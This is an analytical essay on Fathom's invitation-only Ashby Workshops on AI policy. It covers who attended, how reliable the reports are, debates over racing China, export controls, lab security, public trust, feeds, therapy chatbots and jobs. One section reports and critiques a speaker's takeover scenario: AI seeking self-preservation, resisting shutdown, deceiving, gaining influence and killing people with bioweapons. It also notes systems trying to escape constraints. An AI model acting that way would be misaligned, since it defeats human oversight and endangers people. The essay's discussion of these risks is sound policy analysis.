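# The Ashby Workshops: Fathom's meetings on society's transition to advanced AI

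## What the Ashby Workshops are and who attends

The Ashby Workshops are invitation-only meetings on how society should adapt to advanced artificial intelligence. Fathom, a US nonprofit that works on AI policy, has held them twice at the Salamander Resort in Middleburg, Virginia, about an hour from Washington. About 180 people attended in January 2025 and more than 150 in February 2026. They came from AI companies, government, universities, business and civil society. They listened to panels, argued in small groups and worked through scenarios, and Fathom then wrote up what it heard.

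On *The Ashby Workshops*, its website for the 2026 event, Fathom credits conversations at the first meeting, in 2025, with "launching and advancing" a policy model in which private expert bodies would check AI systems for safety. Several US states are now considering the model. Whether the meeting deserves that credit depends partly on who attended and how accurately their discussions were recorded, and Fathom is the main source on both.

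### The organization

Fathom launched in San Francisco in July 2024 with $25 million. In its launch announcement, Fathom (2024) named three founders: Blake Pierson, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, as chief executive; Andrew Freedman, who had implemented Colorado's cannabis regulations, as chief strategic officer; and Julie Crabill as head of communications. Freedman had also led coalition work at Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington government-affairs firm, according to *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), a podcast page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. By June 2026, Fathom listed Freedman as chief executive and Bri Treece as co-founder and president, although the launch announcement had not named Treece as a founder.

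Fathom's stated mission has also changed. In 2024 it talked mostly about listening to people through polls, focus groups and an annual summit, so that it could map "the ambitions of a broad and diverse society" to concrete steps. Two years later it described itself as having "a strong bias toward action", and its staff included a vice president for state policy and another for services to companies that provide AI assurance, meaning outside checks on AI systems. Fathom therefore campaigns for particular policies while also convening the workshops, and it has an interest in what people think the workshops concluded.

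Some of its direction was visible before anyone met in Middleburg. In Fathom's launch poll, 66% of voters saw a role for the federal government in setting guardrails for AI, but 57% did not trust it to govern AI properly. When asked whom they would trust, 65% of likely voters accepted a public-private coalition. Fathom's launch announcement also promised that the first summit would "produce a set of recommendations".

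Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops 2025 Report Highlights* (2025) states, as does the rest of its site, that philanthropists fund the organization and that it takes no donations from corporations, including the companies that build the most capable AI models, or from foreign entities tied to "countries of concern". This rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but as worded it doesn't exclude individuals who made their fortunes in the technology industry. Fathom did not name the donors behind the $25 million when it announced the sum.

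### The name

The workshops take their name from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances it must counter. For example, a thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off can handle cold and mild days, but not hot ones, because neither response cools the room. It needs a third response, such as turning on an air conditioner.

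In *AI's Role in Modern Society*, Gleeson, an attendee, treated Ashby's law as the premise of the whole event, though he called it the law of "Requisite Variability". He wrote that a complex system calls for varied controls, and that "to that end" Fathom brought together experts from different fields and from across the political spectrum. This reasoning is looser than it sounds, because Ashby's law concerns responses that a controller can carry out. A varied group produces varied suggestions, but someone with the power to act on them still has to do so.

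### How a meeting runs

Fathom invites the guests. In *From the Thick of It*, Essig describes how this happened to him. He is a psychoanalyst who co-chairs a council on AI at the American Psychoanalytic Association. Fathom heard about the council, and after several conversations with Fathom's leaders he was invited. At the event, the organizers repeatedly reminded guests of the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, or who attended, without permission. Essig thought the rule worked, since the "heavy hitters" spoke candidly.

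In 2025 the program mixed stage sessions with small groups. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025), the long account of that meeting, records a first day of talks and panels on subjects that included frontier AI companies, regulated industries, venture capital and the arts. The second day turned to geopolitics, democracy and policy in Washington, and included an on-stage interview about the risk of human extinction. Six workshops also took place on the first day:

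1. "US Leadership on AI", on competition with China, energy and skilled workers
2. "Is the Law Ready for AI?", on collusion through algorithms and on who pays for harm
3. "Security in a World with AI", on protecting AI models from theft and sabotage
4. "Unlocking AI's Full Potential Where Markets Fall Short", on problems that companies have little incentive to solve
5. "Making AI Work for the American People", on public trust and education
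6. "AI and American State Capacity", on the government's own ability to use and oversee AI

Fathom assigned Essig to the fourth group. Gleeson was in the second, which dates his undated post to 2025, and spent two and a half hours there. Facilitators led the groups and took notes, which Fathom later condensed into a report. Over meals and drinks, Essig recalls, "everyone was pitching hard for attention". Some people engaged with his worries about the psychological effects of AI, while others told him that better algorithms were all anyone needed. Gleeson described the gathering more warmly, saying that the group grew closer over the days and that "the usual suspects" did not dominate it.

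The 2026 meeting ran from 2 to 4 February. Fathom's report on it, *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), describes facilitated conversations, scenario exercises and tabletop simulations, in which participants take roles and talk through an imagined situation. In one, participants represented the United States and China in negotiations over AI. In another, they responded to a world where AI could replace every job by 2030. There were also workshops on fraud and on children's safety, and in the second, participants sketched an independent body to rate AI products for children.

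It is hard to tell how new the exercises were. Announcing a fellowship program in January 2025, Fathom (2025) said that the first meeting had included "hands-on scenario planning", and Gleeson mentions team exercises. But Fathom's long account of 2025 lists no role-play among the sessions. Simulations seem to have become more prominent in 2026, or at least Fathom wrote more about them.

The dates of the first meeting are also slightly uncertain. Fathom had planned it for 7 to 9 January 2025, but its later accounts give only the month. Essig remembers three days, while Fathom counts two days of programming; an arrival evening could explain the difference. Fathom has called the event annual from the start, but neither the 2026 site nor the 2026 report gives a date for a third meeting in 2027. This doesn't show whether one is planned, since a website promoting one meeting would be unlikely to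 announce the next.

### Who has attended

Fathom gives attendance as 180 for 2025 and "over 150" for 2026, the latter in *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026), a post published two weeks after the second meeting. The event site lists eight guests for 2025. Essig, who was there, repeats six of those names as people who had agreed to let Fathom acknowledge them. Only Fathom names the other two, the former congressmen Patrick McHenry and Mick Mulvaney, though Essig recalls "several current and former members of Congress". Fathom also counts the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball among its "Ashby alumni" on a page written before the 2026 meeting, so both must have attended in 2025. Including Essig and Gleeson, that makes twelve named guests out of 180 for 2025.

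The site's advance program for 2026 lists 48 speakers, some of whom may not have attended. Two episodes of the podcast *Scaling Laws* recorded at the event are better evidence of who was there. Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discussed new models of regulation, and Frazier, Watney and Carson (2026) discussed research funding, immigration and expertise in Congress. The recordings confirm four guests, not counting Freedman, who was a host. Of the four, only Hadfield is on the advance list, so the list was also incomplete.

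| Sector | 2025, named as attending | 2026, confirmed by a recording | 2026, announced as speakers (a selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | None | Sasha Baker (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Brian Peters (Anthropic) |
| Government, serving or former | Patrick McHenry, Mick Mulvaney, Megan Smith (former US chief technology officer) | None | Jonathan Berry (Department of Labor), Ethan Klein (White House science office) |
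| Universities and policy institutes | Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Tino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment), Lawrence Lessig (Harvard), Jason Matheny (RAND), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), Dean Ball (Mercatus Center) | Gillian Hadfield, Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), Caleb Watney (Institute for Progress) | Anton Korinek (University of Virginia), Helen Toner (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |
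| Civil society, professions and faith | Todd Essig (psychoanalyst) | Austin Carson (SeedAI) | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy & Technology), Father Michael Baggot (Catholic scholar) |
| Business and the arts | None | None | Jeff McMillan (Morgan Stanley), Brad Thompson (Target), Alicia Vikander (actress) |

The table leaves out Gleeson, who does not mention his job in his post. An entry of "None" means only that no name is public. For instance, Fathom's 2026 report describes a panel of national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so people from all three companies attended, but identifying them from the speaker list would be guesswork.

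Several of the named people have ties to the host. Fathom lists Bengio, Hadfield and Ball as affiliates, along with two of the announced 2026 speakers, Gregory Allen of CSIS and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball became a Fathom fellow within weeks of the first meeting. Centers at RAND and CSIS were the first two members of Fathom's research network in 2024. Conveners generally invite people they know, and these ties aren't improper, but Fathom chose the guests partly from its own circle, so their agreement doesn't show what experts in general think. Gleeson recalls that no one argued against AI or suggested halting its development, which roughly indicates the limits of the views represented.

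### The reports and their limits

Fathom produced more than one version of its 2025 report. The short public one, Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025), has an introduction and a section called "Toward a Wide Middle Way", which sets out the ideas that Fathom found to have "broad support". The long one has the same section, followed by notes on each stage session, a summary of each workshop and an appendix of "lightly edited" workshop notes. Essig also mentions two versions, a public summary and a "more comprehensive report for attendees only". The long version, which Fathom put online, is probably the attendees' report. Fathom does not identify it as such, but in the introduction it invites "its guests" to get in touch, whereas in the short version it invites "those interested".

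The long report is much more useful, because readers can trace a remark from the session notes to the summary. In the appendix notes on the law workshop, one participant observes that the room "seems to be more on the side of favoring up-front regulation". In the workshop summary, guests "leaned in favor" of upfront requirements for high-risk outcomes. In the opening section, which covers the whole meeting, "many if not most" guests favor up-front guardrails and testing. That version omits an objector who wanted to see specific market failures before any rule. The final wording may still be fair, since speakers in other sessions also asked for safety testing. But Fathom reports no vote or show of hands, so "broad support" could mean most of 180 people or the more vocal half of one workshop. Fathom also gives satisfaction figures, including that nine in ten would recommend the event to a peer,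 without saying how many people answered.

The long report refers to speakers by pronouns and labels such as "the first panelist" or "the speaker". The labels restart in each session, so "the second panelist" may be a different person from one session to the next. Readers can assess a speaker's argument but not the speaker's expertise or interests, and the interests matter a good deal when the remark is about, say, how AI companies should be regulated. Fathom also estimates that many of the most valuable insights came from dinners and corridor conversations that the report does not capture.

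The 2026 report is less detailed and has no session notes to check its summary against. In it, Fathom summarizes the "sharpest moments," adds its own recommendations, and quotes only people who gave explicit consent.

Attendees' accounts agree with Fathom's 2025 notes on some points. Essig recalls a speaker who distinguished four separate conversations about AI policy, and the long report's notes on the opening talk list the same four. Essig had seen Fathom's reports by the time he wrote, so his memory is not fully independent of them. Gleeson's post is a better check because he wrote it about a week after the meeting. He left the law workshop thinking about FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms, as a model for overseeing AI, and Fathom's notes on that workshop record a discussion of the same idea.

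## Views on racing China, security and loss of control

According to Fathom's report on the 2025 meeting, guests agreed most strongly that the public needs to learn about AI and that the United States must lead the world in it.

Guests wanted the United States to lead in AI capabilities, energy, data, talent and governance, and in how well people and institutions take up AI and adjust to it. They agreed that data centers need more power, that the grid needs upgrading, and that both depend on faster permits, but they were unsure whether to seek reform from Congress or the states. In the workshop on US leadership, someone proposed nuclear plants, which would take perhaps six years, while most renewable projects could start at once. On talent, some guests put immigration reform first and others wanted to train Americans. Guests also wanted scientists to use data that federal agencies, national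 laboratories and universities already hold.

This goal is broad enough that someone who wants stricter testing and someone who wants fewer rules can both support it, if "leadership" includes governance as well as speed. One workshop participant pointed out that the group was assuming AI will make Americans richer and safer, and that coming first brings an advantage, or coming second a serious disadvantage. Another asked why nobody had mentioned China. Speakers discussed both points on stage the next day.

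### Reaching the frontier before China

The strongest case for racing combines what two speakers said on the geopolitics panel. One pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, as a million geniuses working at machine speed without sleep. A country with AGI would gain economic and military power and shape the norms and values built into AI elsewhere. He thought the US could get there first because it had the best engineers and because export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, kept China short of computing power. But this advantage would not last. If the US slowed down, the accidents people fear could still happen, and a rival would be ahead as well.

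Another panelist addressed who in the US should control AGI. He was terrified by the idea of private corporations having it, and wanted frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, under government contract within months. He argued that companies may sincerely promise safety, but the need for profit will eventually make them cut corners. If the companies were under contract, the national laboratories could make sure that the required testing took place. The panelist who had pictured the million geniuses suggested that the government help companies get far more computing power in exchange for letting officials evaluate their models and run classified simulations.

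Participants in the workshop on lab security thought that state hackers could break into leading AI companies if they made it a priority, then plant backdoors or steal model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). One participant said that government contracts were the only method that had ever made companies take their own security seriously. The group listed what contracts could require, including penetration tests by the National Security Agency and programs to catch disloyal insiders. It also proposed a classified channel for warnings about threats and a limited security clearance for lab staff, open to vetted foreigners so that labs would not lose talent. One participant objected that the whole discussion assumed secret weights, since thieves have no reason to break into a company that publishes its weights.

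The case for racing is weakest in its assumption that winning would bring a large advantage. A few months matter enormously if the first country to reach AGI keeps its lead for good, but if others catch up within a year, those months matter much less and cutting corners to gain them seems not worth the risk. The panelist who described the million geniuses gave a reason to doubt that the lead would last: he was confident that US companies would reach AGI first, but feared that China would adopt AI faster and spread "good enough" systems around the world. The remaining panelist worried that the leading country could cause accidents by deploying AI carelessly and tempt others to cut corners as they catch up.

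The US lead may also be narrower than the panel suggested. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) agreed that the US was ahead at the frontier and that staying ahead could decide its military and economic position. But he judged that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lagged only in computing power. If he is right, the US lead depends largely on chips and on whether export controls work.

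### Measures for an uncertain timetable

The speaker on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, accepted that nobody knew when or whether it would arrive. When he polled machine-learning experts in 2014, most doubted that anyone would ever achieve it. By 2025, he said, the same experts expected it within a decade. Their forecasts have changed so much that the latest one may also be wrong.

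He feared that a country with millions of automated engineers could design new cyberweapons, use them to disable its rivals' AI projects, and so gain a permanent monopoly. Rivals who expected this would have a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. He compared the situation to the Cold War arms race but thought it could be more intense, because development is faster and a weapons program is hard to tell apart from a commercial one.

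His answer was a list of twelve measures that he considered cheap and useful whether or not superintelligence was near. Four would keep AI capabilities from adversaries or track their progress:

- stronger export controls
- better security at labs and data centers
- "know your customer" checks, so that cloud providers do not unwittingly train large models for adversaries
- more intelligence on foreign AI efforts

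Six more would help the government understand AI and respond to it. He wanted test beds where third parties could evaluate models, research on controlling AI systems, crisis exercises for policymakers, more capacity in government, security clearances for outside experts, and federal contracts that could set security requirements for labs. The last two were diplomatic. The US would offer other countries a "grand bargain" with local benefits for joining its AI ecosystem, and it would keep talking to competitors, especially China, about shared dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons and the loss of human control over nuclear launches.

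This approach is attractive because people can act without first agreeing on a forecast. Crisis exercises, for instance, cost little and would help officials in many emergencies. Export controls are harder to judge without a forecast. They reduce US chipmakers' sales and give China a reason to build its own industry, so whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how much a temporary lead in computing power matters. That depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive, which is the question the speaker was trying to avoid.

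The same reasoning appears in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which the economics blog *Noahpinion* published in August 2026. The list includes diplomacy to keep open the option of international cooperation. Progress on third-party testing has been slower than the 2025 speaker wanted but better than a panelist in the session on Washington policy predicted. The panelist expected the incoming Trump administration to cut the government's AI institutes, but it kept the US AI Safety Institute under a new name, and a June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, that process is still voluntary, contested and incomplete.

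### The danger from the companies' own systems

In an on-stage interview about human extinction, another speaker argued that it was a mistake to worry only about China. The US also had to avoid "creating monsters at home". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems achieve goals, and capable ones form subgoals along the way.
2. Developers cannot reliably choose or predict those subgoals.
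3. Staying switched on and gaining power are natural subgoals, because they help with so many other goals. Some people may also give a system the goal of self-preservation on purpose.
4. People would want to switch off anything more powerful than themselves. A system that wants to keep running therefore has a reason to control people or get rid of them.
5. Society can restrain any one person, because people have similar levels of intellect. It may be unable to restrain a system that is much smarter than everyone.
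6. So building such systems before anyone knows how to control them risks human extinction.

He thought current training methods made this worse. Developers train models to maximize a reward, and the best way to do that is to take control of whatever gives the reward. They also train models to imitate people, who can be deceptive.

The interviewer objected that people have survival instincts too, and governments still manage to regulate them. The speaker granted that an AI would need people until robots could run industry, but thought it could use that time to gain influence. In his account, it would plan silently at first, then win people over with medical advances, money or advice, and kill them with bioweapons once it no longer needed them.

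Step 3 needs the most support. Self-preservation may be useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that a trained system will pursue it strongly enough to resist its operators. Developers could also try to train systems to accept being switched off. The speaker would presumably answer that nobody knows how to do this reliably, which is step 2. A panelist in another session offered a little evidence for his view, saying that as developers make systems more intelligent, the systems try to escape their constraints a tiny fraction of the time. That makes the worry more than hypothetical, but it doesn't show how often a more capable system would try to escape or whether it would succeed.

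The speaker proposed building AI without goals. A dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. A "scientist AI" would understand the world, explain data and even plan experiments, but it would have no goals of its own. He believed this was technically feasible and was about to publish a paper on training methods. He also admitted that companies were under commercial pressure to build agents, and that someone could easily turn a scientist AI into a dangerous tool. The second problem seems serious, because if a model can plan an experiment, a simple program can keep asking it for the next step and carry out the answers, and the combination behaves much like an agent. Access to scientist AI would therefore still need strict control.

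To counter the commercial pressure, he proposed making AI companies buy insurance against the damage their systems could cause. Companies would have to be honest with themselves about the risks, and any that could not find an insurer would have to make money some other way. This could work well for a disaster that costs billions, but less well for extinction, because insurers could not pay out afterwards and so have little reason to include that risk in the premium.

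### Control, diffusion and trust

People who hold any of these views can support better lab security and outside testing. They disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether the US gains more from controlling AI or from spreading it, and how much to trust companies on safety.

The argument about control began in the 2025 workshop on US leadership, where one participant pointed out that Texas Instruments chips reach China inside calculators, so stopping the spread of technology may be impossible. The group thought the US could still manage the terms on which AI spreads. It also considered doing nothing until AI had spread, but found this too risky because nobody could reverse the spread.

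At the 2026 meeting, former White House AI officials from the Biden and Trump administrations continued the argument. One said the evidence for continued AI progress justified export controls. The other wanted policy to remain flexible across several technical futures. Fathom does not say which official took which side, but describes the dispute as one about whether America's advantage comes from "controlling or diffusing AI capabilities". The official who wanted flexibility started from much the same uncertainty as the 2025 speaker on superintelligence, who had listed export controls as a safe bet, so uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether to use them. The choice also depends on which mistake is harder to undo. Either could be hard to reverse, because the US cannot recall chips it has sold or easily get rid of a Chinese chip industry that its controls helped to create.

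Anthropic argued for export controls in a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, crediting them with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it benefits if the controls hold them back. Speakers on a panel described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* thought that China's strength lay less in frontier breakthroughs than in spreading AI across its economy, and that export controls were reshaping its progress without halting it. Both accounts could be right, because the controls could slow China at the frontier while doing little to stop the "good enough" systems that worried the geopolitics panelist.

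Trust in companies was low even on the 2025 panel about frontier labs. One speaker warned that companies with superhuman AI would become ungovernable. He imagined aliens visiting Earth and being confused that no government institution oversaw the creation of superintelligence. The advocate of government contracts and the advocate of scientist AI also distrusted the companies' incentives but drew different conclusions. Contracts would bring the labs closer to the state and keep them racing, while scientist AI would need research outside the usual market, paid for by philanthropists, governments or patient investors.

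In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Center for American Progress noted that neither of two companies that had talked of pausing had formally done so. They may still have been sincere. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, which is a good reason to want a government to coordinate the pause.

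### When to negotiate with China

Participants in the 2026 US-China role-play concluded that the best time for diplomacy may be when the US is ahead. Although the leading country has the least need to bargain, they reasoned that China has the most to gain from a deal when it is behind. They also found that they could not negotiate abroad without first agreeing on what the US wanted at home.

A role-play is good at exposing gaps like that one, because participants may not notice that their country lacks a position until they have to present it. *Simulating U.S. grand strategy to train current and future policy leaders* (Nguna, 2026), an account of another US-China exercise, argues for simulations on the grounds that classroom teaching cannot reproduce the pressure and ambiguity of real decisions. But a role-play cannot show what Beijing would actually do, because its version of China is only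 as accurate as the participants' beliefs. The real Chinese government might refuse a deal that seemed to lock it into second place. Fathom does not say who played China, what the rules were or whether anyone repeated the exercise. A more international group might help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CoC Fifteenth Annual Conference Report 2026* (2026) describes an exercise on frontier AI at a meeting of 33 people from 18 countries, although they came from policy institutes and would also have been guessing at what governments would do.

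Events later in 2026 fit the point about domestic agreement better than the one about timing. In *Ahead of Beijing*, published before the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described a visit to China in which they presented loss of control over AI as a shared danger. The two presidents discussed AI "guardrails", but Trump gave few specifics (Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026). By August, the two countries were moving further apart, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Asia Society found that no single US institution was clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China over AI risks, a problem close to the one the participants had run into.

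### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

On the 2025 panel about frontier labs, one speaker said it was "almost impossible to overrate the pace of progress". A year later, national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told guests that they struggled to convey that pace to policymakers and the public. One wanted people to understand "how crazy fast this feels". Companies benefit when people think their technology is advancing quickly, which is a reason to check such remarks against results.

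The other speaker on the 2025 panel described a math test, written by Fields Medal winners, that people had expected to stay difficult for AI for years. AI models answered 2% of its questions correctly in September 2024, and a new OpenAI model answered 25% that December. The description fits FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The jump was newsworthy, but the 25% came from OpenAI's own testing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch was not involved in that testing, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different set of problems than Epoch did in its later tests.

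The speaker expected that within a year AI might start to surpass the smartest people at many tasks. In mathematics, that forecast now looks cautious about how far AI would go, though slightly early. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, AI models had collectively solved 20 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last one.

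By then AI was also solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the prestigious Millennium problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

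These successes don't show how often AI fails because, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, companies announce the problems their models solve but not all the ones they attempt. They gave five models the same 68 open problems, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. So AI could already make major discoveries in mathematics, but not yet cheaply and on demand.

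How relevant this is to superintelligence depends on whether the same ability carries over to other work. Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In 2025, a panelist in the session on Washington policy doubted that Congress would respond to mathematical results. He thought Congress would need a clear signal from security or the workforce, and he could not think of one on the way. By August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, and said its cyber capabilities were doubling every five months.

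## Views on public trust, jobs and children's safety

Guests at the 2025 meeting saw public trust as part of American leadership, because a country gains little from having the best AI models if its people don't want to use them. Fathom lists the importance of trust among the guests' points of strong agreement. They also agreed that most Americans felt worried or unsure about AI, but they explained this in two ways that call for different remedies.

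### Ignorance or experience

One explanation is that people distrust AI because they aren't familiar with it. Participants in the workshop on making AI work for Americans cited a report in which 74% of Americans felt they knew little or nothing about how to use it. If so, the solution is AI literacy, the ability to use AI and judge what it produces. Guests wanted literacy programs in schools and companies. They expected people to trust AI more once they were familiar with it and no longer feared being left behind.

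The other explanation is that people distrust AI because of what they have already seen. Some participants in the same workshop felt that society had "lost" its first encounter with AI, which came through social media. In the workshop on market failures, participants complained that products such as endless feeds erode people's control over their own actions, and that AI developers have nothing like the Hippocratic Oath. If distrust is a fair response to how companies behave, companies need different incentives. Proposals included outside testing and certification, stronger rights over personal data, and boards that hold executives to account. Gleeson also leaned this way. He left the meeting optimistic about AI, but more skeptical of the business models behind it than of the technology.

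Many guests seem to have held both views at once. In its summary of the market-failures workshop, Fathom records that transparency alone "doesn't resolve the power dynamics" and, in the next sentence, that education is the key. But education doesn't obviously change who holds power either, and someone who learns how a feed makes money from her attention may well trust the feed less.

Polls give some support to the explanation from experience. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 58% of Americans in November 2025 thought more AI in daily life was bad for society, up from 52% in April 2024. The whole increase was in the share calling it "very bad". Yet AI is no longer unfamiliar. In a national survey by Fathom, nearly two-thirds of Americans used it regularly, and they wanted stronger oversight. This isn't decisive, because the people who turned against AI may be the ones who don't use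 it. But 75% of Pew's respondents also thought influential people understood the challenges in their lives "not too well" or "not at all well", and a course on AI would do little to change that.

Speakers from regulated industries described trust in more practical terms. One, from a hospital network, thought that trust in healthcare begins with the staff. His network had involved nurses in building a tool to predict which patients would need intensive care. Another recalled that billing errors followed the opening of an electricity market to competition. Customers did not recognize the errors as mistakes and lost trust in the companies. For those customers, trust meant reliable power and a predictable bill.

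### The feed as a misaligned AI

A speaker on AI and democracy made the fullest argument about incentives. He started from a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs". A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers or users don't want. The speaker's argument went like this:

1. Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer.
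2. They design their products around human weaknesses, such as our attraction to random rewards and our inability to stop when content never runs out.
3. Their algorithms learn that hateful and polarizing posts hold attention best, and show people more of them.
4. People end up in separate realities, angry at opponents they know little about, and democracy gets weaker.

He thinks this damage comes more from human weakness than from AI's capabilities, so it begins long before AI matches human intelligence.

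He then complicated Altman's remark by suggesting that corporations and democracies are themselves a kind of "analog AI", because people built them to pursue goals. A feed that divides voters can be well aligned with the company that runs it even though it is misaligned with democracy. This seems right, and it implies that better technical control over AI would not help if the company already has the feed it wants.

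As evidence for separate realities, he compared support for two presidents. Support for Richard Nixon fell at the same rate in both parties before he resigned, when Americans were all watching the same story. Support for Donald Trump in his first term stayed steady within each party whatever happened. The contrast is suggestive, but social media feeds are only one possible cause, since partisan cable news and talk radio were dividing audiences before social media existed.

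He also cited Pew surveys on whether Americans have a good deal of confidence in the political wisdom of the American people, saying that the share who did fell from 64% in 1997 to 34% in 2019. Confidence did fall, but he had the second date wrong. Pew Research Center's *Declining Confidence in Political Wisdom of Americans* confirms the 64%, since it reports 57% in 2007, seven points lower than a decade earlier. The 34% comes from Pew Research Center's *Beyond Distrust* (2015). By March 2019 the share had risen to 39%, according to Pew Research Center's *Little Public Support for Reductions in Federal Spending*.

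The correct dates partly support his argument. Most of the fall came between 2007 and 2015, as social media spread, although those years also included a financial crisis. But confidence then rose a little while social media remained in use. Confidence also seems to depend on who wins elections. Among Republicans, it dropped from 54% to 43% in a single year, during which their party lost the House of Representatives.

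For the short term, the speaker suggested new laws, pressure on the business model, or a prompt that tells heavy users to take a break. For the long term, he hoped for citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly chosen, representative group of people studies a policy question away from the influence of the feeds. Iceland, Ireland and France have used them on divisive issues. *Protected Democracy* (Lessig, 2025), a law journal article, proposes a similar form of protected deliberation to safeguard democracy as AI spreads.

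An assembly would give its members the two things guests asked for, time to learn and freedom from feeds that compete for their attention, but everyone else would still be using those feeds. The Pew figures are also a problem for assemblies, since people who doubt other Americans' political judgment have little reason to defer to a random sample of them. The speaker hoped that assemblies would restore confidence in that judgment by showing what ordinary people can do, but this would work only if the public paid attention to the assemblies.

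### A psychoanalyst's case against therapy chatbots

Essig applied the worry about incentives to mental health. He told other guests that people were forming emotionally significant relationships with chatbots, and that companies should not decide, for profit, "who and how to love". Guests took his concern more seriously when he compared it with the harm social media had already done.

Many of them thought therapy chatbots were the obvious answer to the shortage of care. Essig objected that nobody was clearly accountable when a chatbot did harm, and that simulated empathy does not work the way real empathy does. He also thought insurers would favor chatbots because they are profitable, whether or not patients got better. He compared the chatbots to an unproven drug that helps some people, annoys others and kills a few. He cited a teenager who killed himself to join his Character.AI chatbot.

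He proposed using AI to train more and better human clinicians instead. He would fund this by cutting out the companies that manage mental health benefits, which he said drain hundreds of billions of dollars from the system. He admitted this was unlikely. He was also willing to keep the chatbots if companies sold them as "interactive self-help" and not as therapists.

Essig's comparison with a drug is the best part of his case, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. If a drug helps some people and kills others, regulators want trials to find out who is at risk, and they may approve it for the rest. His claim about empathy would rule out replacing therapists even if trials went well, but it needs more support. Some people evidently feel better after talking to a chatbot, as he acknowledged, and for someone who can't get a therapist, the alternative may be no care at all.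 Essig also belongs to a profession that chatbots could replace, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

He wrote that he had not directly changed anything. He called his own concerns "small potatoes" next to the much larger economic, security and political interests. But he believed he had indirectly influenced several points of consensus, as "one voice in a chorus".

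The record is consistent with that modest assessment. Fathom's summary of his workshop mentions the unintended harms of social media and dating apps, and the value of keeping some "friction" in life, such as time spent chatting with colleagues. These points are close to his themes, but other participants could have raised them. The summary doesn't mention his proposal for training clinicians, and another workshop listed "personalized therapy" among the opportunities AI offers Americans.

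### Jobs, and what people are for

Guests in 2025 expected AI to displace some workers, especially in mid-level service jobs, and one speaker warned members of Congress to watch for effects in their own districts. The panelist who saw no signal strong enough to make Congress act reasoned that AI was improving quickly in laboratories, but companies were much slower to adopt new technology. He thought self-driving vehicles might become common enough to matter, but found it hard to imagine anything else displacing enough workers within four years to force a government response.

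The mood had changed by 2026. Someone on that year's workforce panel said, "Worker anxiety is through the roof," and the audience was visibly uncomfortable when a panelist suggested preparing for AI that is a very good substitute for human workers. According to Fathom, Anthropic told guests that Claude now did 100% of the company's coding, up from 40–60% five months earlier.

That remarkable change concerns one task at a company that makes and sells the tool and employs people who know exactly how to use it. Software engineers also decide what to build and check whether it works, so a company can stop writing code by hand and still need engineers. Guests also heard that other organizations were not getting the returns they expected from AI because they had to reorganize their work before it could help much. This is the delay that the 2025 panelist had described. Anthropic's figure shows how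 short that delay can be under ideal conditions, but the disappointing returns suggest that most employers don't have them.

His forecast runs until early 2029, so neither side has won yet. It combines a forecast about jobs with one about politics. Congress may act if companies dismiss many workers at once, because those losses are easy to see. But if companies hire fewer people instead, young applicants could suffer for years without creating the sense of crisis that he thought Congress needed. He had named security as the other possible trigger, and there the government responded sooner than he expected, with the executive order of June 2026, though that came from the president rather than Congress.

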